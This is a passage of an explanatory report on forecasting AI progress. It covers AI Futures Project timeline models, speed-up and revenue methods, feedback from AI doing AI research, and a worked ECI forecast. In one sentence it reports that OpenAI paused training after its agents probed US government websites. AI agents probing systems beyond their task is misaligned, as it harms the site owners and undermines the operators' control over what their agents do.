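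The forecast still depends heavily on the choice of curve. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating curve with an ordinary exponential and kept his other estimates, the date moved five years later, to 2034. With a doubling time of four months, the exponential gave 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, points out that the model has 33 parameters, and that changing the one that controls how fast doubling times shrink could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

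By April 2026 the forecasts had moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he had also cut the 80 per cent horizon required for an automated coder from three years of work to one.

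A plain exponential shows how much each change matters. The longest 80 per cent horizon was then about 1.5 hours. Reaching three years of work, or 6,000 hours, takes 12 doublings, which is five and a half years at the old rate. Reaching 2,000 hours takes 10.4 doublings, or three and a half years at the new one. About three-quarters of the difference comes from the faster doubling time, and the rest from the lower requirement. (Kokotajlo's own dates are earlier because his curve accelerates and AI helps with the research.)

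Other forecasters changed direction at about the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) found that several moved their dates later during 2025, while everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. Its author adds that forecasters who can guess which way they will revise next should make the change now.

### Three ways to decide when AI can replace the coders

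The weakest part of the calculation was the guess about what time horizon an automated coder needs. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80 per cent horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, or nearly three and a half years if each doubling takes four months. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added two alternatives to the time horizon, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue.

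A speed-up of 2 means that programmers work twice as fast with AI, and a speed-up of 1 means that it doesn't help at all. The group's simplified version assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially, which gives this formula:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))

The first row of the table uses Kokotajlo's median estimates. Each of the others changes one of them.

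| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Speed-up needed | Months from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |

The required speed-up now matters much less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure the full model implies, adds less than four months. Most of the uncertainty comes from the present speed-up, which someone could in principle measure. A METR study of developers found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported a typical speed-up of 4.

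Anthropic's surveys are also the main evidence for the doubling time. The reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the speed-up minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model behind the second figure was well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly to defer to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The two surveys aren't closely comparable, since the first figure is a median for people chosen as the heaviest users of Claude Code. Programmers have also in the past overestimated how much AI helps them. A constant bias would change the doubling time less than the estimated speed-up itself, but a growing bias would make progress look too fast.

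The group bases its revenue forecast on recent data, in which the leading AI developer's annual revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Because the forecast is tied to the ECI instead of the date, a slowdown in building data centres would also slow the forecast growth in revenue. The forecaster must still guess a company's annual revenue when it first has an automated coder. If that revenue is $100 billion and grows sixfold a year, within the group's range of five to seven, it would reach $1 trillion in 15 months and $3 trillion in 23. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company reserves for customers, neither of which measures coding ability.

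The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three use the same model of how effective compute will grow. The group concedes it may have chosen numbers that confirmed its existing views. Lifland also looked at results from the simplified version before setting his own estimates for the speed-up.

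The August update gives the speed-up the most weight and makes the overall dates slightly earlier. It also allows for the time needed to retrain models with new methods, which lowers the chance of very fast progress after the automated coder arrives. The forecasters then adjust the result by hand. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's probabilities for an automated coder were too high, at 70 per cent by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He lowered them to 60 and 80 per cent.

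### AI 2027 compared with events

The group also makes forecasts by comparing the pace of events with the pace in its 2025 story. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace on measurable predictions at about 65 per cent of the story's. The August update raised this to between 70 and 90 per cent. Some of the rise may come from changes in method, since the group had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025.

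To convert pace into calendar time, the group dates the story's automated coder to the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75 per cent of the story's pace, the coder would arrive after 28 months, in August 2027. At 60 per cent, it would arrive after 35 months, in early 2028.

The average hides large differences between the predictions. Revenue has run ahead of the story, according to a comment by one of the graders on Second Thoughts, but the speed-up from AI has lagged. The AI Futures Project wrote under its grading that its estimate of the speed-up in late 2025 was about the same as its earlier estimate for early 2025, because METR's developer study had persuaded it that AI had been helping less from the start. The speed-up bears more directly than revenue on when AI will automate research, so an average that lets high revenue offset a low speed-up may make the story look closer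 to schedule than it is.

The predictions about politics were less accurate. In the story, China merges its AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power in mid-2026, which the group says doesn't seem to have happened. The story's estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models, about six months, was close to the ECI's estimate of about seven.

Even a perfect grade so far would be weak evidence about the rest of the story, because the early chapters mostly continue trends that were visible in 2025, while the later ones depend on AI making AI research much faster.

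### When AI speeds up AI research

People did nearly all AI research before 2025, so the trends up to then mainly reflect how fast people improved AI. If AI does a growing share of that research, a trend line fitted to those years will be too low, and a forecaster can't tell from the old data by how much. To estimate the gap, the forecaster would need to know how much AI speeds up research and how much the extra research improves the next AI.

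Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the feedback between AI capability and AI research as a loop of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Suppose that making AI 1 per cent more capable raises research output by 0.3 per cent, and that 1 per cent more research output makes the next AI 0.5 per cent more capable. The product of these elasticities is 0.15, so an initial improvement of 10 per cent leads to a further 1.5 per cent, then about 0.2 per cent, and the total levels off just below 12 per cent. If the product were above 1, each addition would be larger than the last and the acceleration would sustain itself.

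Cunningham and colleagues find in a rough calculation that the loops aren't yet strong enough for that, although the loops seem to be getting stronger. They also allow that AI could improve at AI research benchmarks without improving at other valuable work. In that case, a forecast of faster AI research would not imply equally fast progress in law or accounting.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a similar threshold, modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. The threshold applies to the ratio between the strength of the feedback and the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When this ratio is above 1, improvements amplify one another from one generation of AI to the next. The ratio can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid while the ratio is below 1 for other reasons, such as more spending. The speed of progress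 is therefore not enough to tell whether the threshold has been passed.

Kwa's research note gives a simple way to estimate the effect. His model has eight parameters and uses this formula for research output:

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is the amount of human labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and C is computing power. If AI can do half the tasks, people put twice as much labour into each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ describe how much output rises with labour and computing power. In Kwa's ranges, α is roughly 0.2, because extra researchers achieve little without more computing power for their experiments. Automating 99 per cent of tasks would multiply the labour on each remaining task by 100, but would multiply output by only 100^0.2, or about 2.5.

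The share of tasks that AI can do, f, follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could do about 38 per cent of the tasks in January 2026, and reaching 99 per cent would take about two million times more effective compute. His starting growth rates are fivefold a year for software and 2.6-fold for chips, or 13-fold together. At that pace, AI would reach 99 per cent in 5.7 years, in September 2031. In the full model, automation speeds up software progress but computing power grows more slowly after 2029, and its median date is 2032.

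Kwa wanted to backtest the model, but there was too little automation before 2025 for a backtest to be informative. A forecaster therefore has to rely on a causal model to account for feedback, without a useful check against past data.

There is good evidence that AI has taken on much more research work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) describes shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

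It is much less clear how much this work has sped up progress. If Claude had fully automated 26 per cent of tasks, research output would rise by only 6 per cent under Kwa's formula with α set to 0.2. Yet METR estimates that Anthropic's models have recently improved almost twice as fast as before. Either most of that acceleration has other causes, such as more computing power, or the formula greatly understates AI's contribution.

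Evidence from individual tasks gives less support for a strong effect. The 80 per cent horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks has barely risen, and Naam reads the results on these tasks as showing little progress. In the contest that METR used for its expenditure horizon, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, but The Decoder reports that AI agents had contributed little. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many observers think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If so, the first gains from using agents will be larger than later ones.

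For a forecast one year ahead, feedback is a serious possibility but not the most likely reason for a change of pace. A forecaster can give it a probability without deciding whether the most aggressive models are right.

### A worked forecast of the best ECI score

This forecast of the best ECI score in September 2027 starts from GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 in September 2026. A forecaster with a newer record can substitute its score and date. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, the AI Futures Project uses 15, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year. At 15 points a year, the trend gives 182.

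The starting score needs as much care as the slope. In August, the AI Futures Project put the current ECI at 161. A forecast made then would have been about six points lower for nearly the same target date, equal to almost five months of progress.

Technical evidence can give reasons to forecast slower or faster growth than the trend. Growth could slow if reinforcement learning comes to need as much compute as Ord expects, or if chips and money run short. It could speed up if AI makes researchers more productive, or if someone finds another method as important as reasoning training.

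Neither method accounts for deliberate pauses in training. The trend comes from years in which companies rarely stopped training for safety reasons, and experiments show only what training would achieve if it went ahead. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites. If the trend is 15 points a year, a two-week halt across the field would lower the forecast by about 0.6 points, and a six-month halt would lower it by 7.5. To estimate the chance of a long pause, a forecaster has to look at incidents, company policies and politics.

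The rates and probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Case | Rise in a year | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading companies stop training or hold back their best models for eight months | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning becomes expensive, or chips and money run short | 9 | 25% | 2.25 |
| The trend continues | 15 | 40% | 6.0 |
| AI speeds up AI research | 22 | 20% | 4.4 |
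| A new method arrives | 30 | 5% | 1.5 |

The 22-point figure for faster research is about halfway between the trend and METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, because what happened at Anthropic may not hold for the whole field. The figure for a new method adds a 7.5-point jump to growth at 1.5 times the trend rate. The jump is equal to o1's lead over the best ordinary model in 2024.

The contributions add up to 14.65 points, so the mean forecast is about 182, the same as the trend alone. Suppose the actual result varies around each case's figure with a standard deviation of 3 points, because of release dates and revisions to the index. The trend alone then gives an 80 per cent range of 178 to 186, while combining all five cases gives 173 to 191, which is more than twice as wide. The top of the wider range corresponds to a time horizon about 16 times as long as the bottom, using Ho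 and colleagues' conversion to METR's scale.

Shifting 20 percentage points of weight from the trend to faster research raises the mean by only 1.4 points, because the two cases end seven points apart. Over three years at constant rates, they would end 21 points apart, so errors in the weights matter more for longer forecasts.

The forecaster can update the weights before the year is over. Suppose the best score in March 2027 is 178, a rise of 11 points in six months. If the score rises evenly through the year in each case and the standard deviation is still 3 points, Bayes' rule raises the probability of faster research from 20 to 45 per cent, equal to the probability that the trend continues. A score of 171 would instead raise the probability of slower technical progress from 25 to 45 per cent and that of a long pause from 10 to 16 per cent.

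A low score could mean either that training had become less effective or that companies had held training back, so the forecaster would also need to know whether the largest training runs had gone ahead. After a high score, repeated measurements of how much AI speeds up researchers at several companies would help distinguish feedback from a single successful model. If those measurements stayed near 1.2 while the index kept rising quickly, more computing power or a new method would be a more likely explanation than feedback.

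Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has stated that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Halstead's 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 rests on that assumption. Someone who sees a 20 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to delay the automated coder past that date should lower the figure to 48 per cent, which is 80 per cent of 60.
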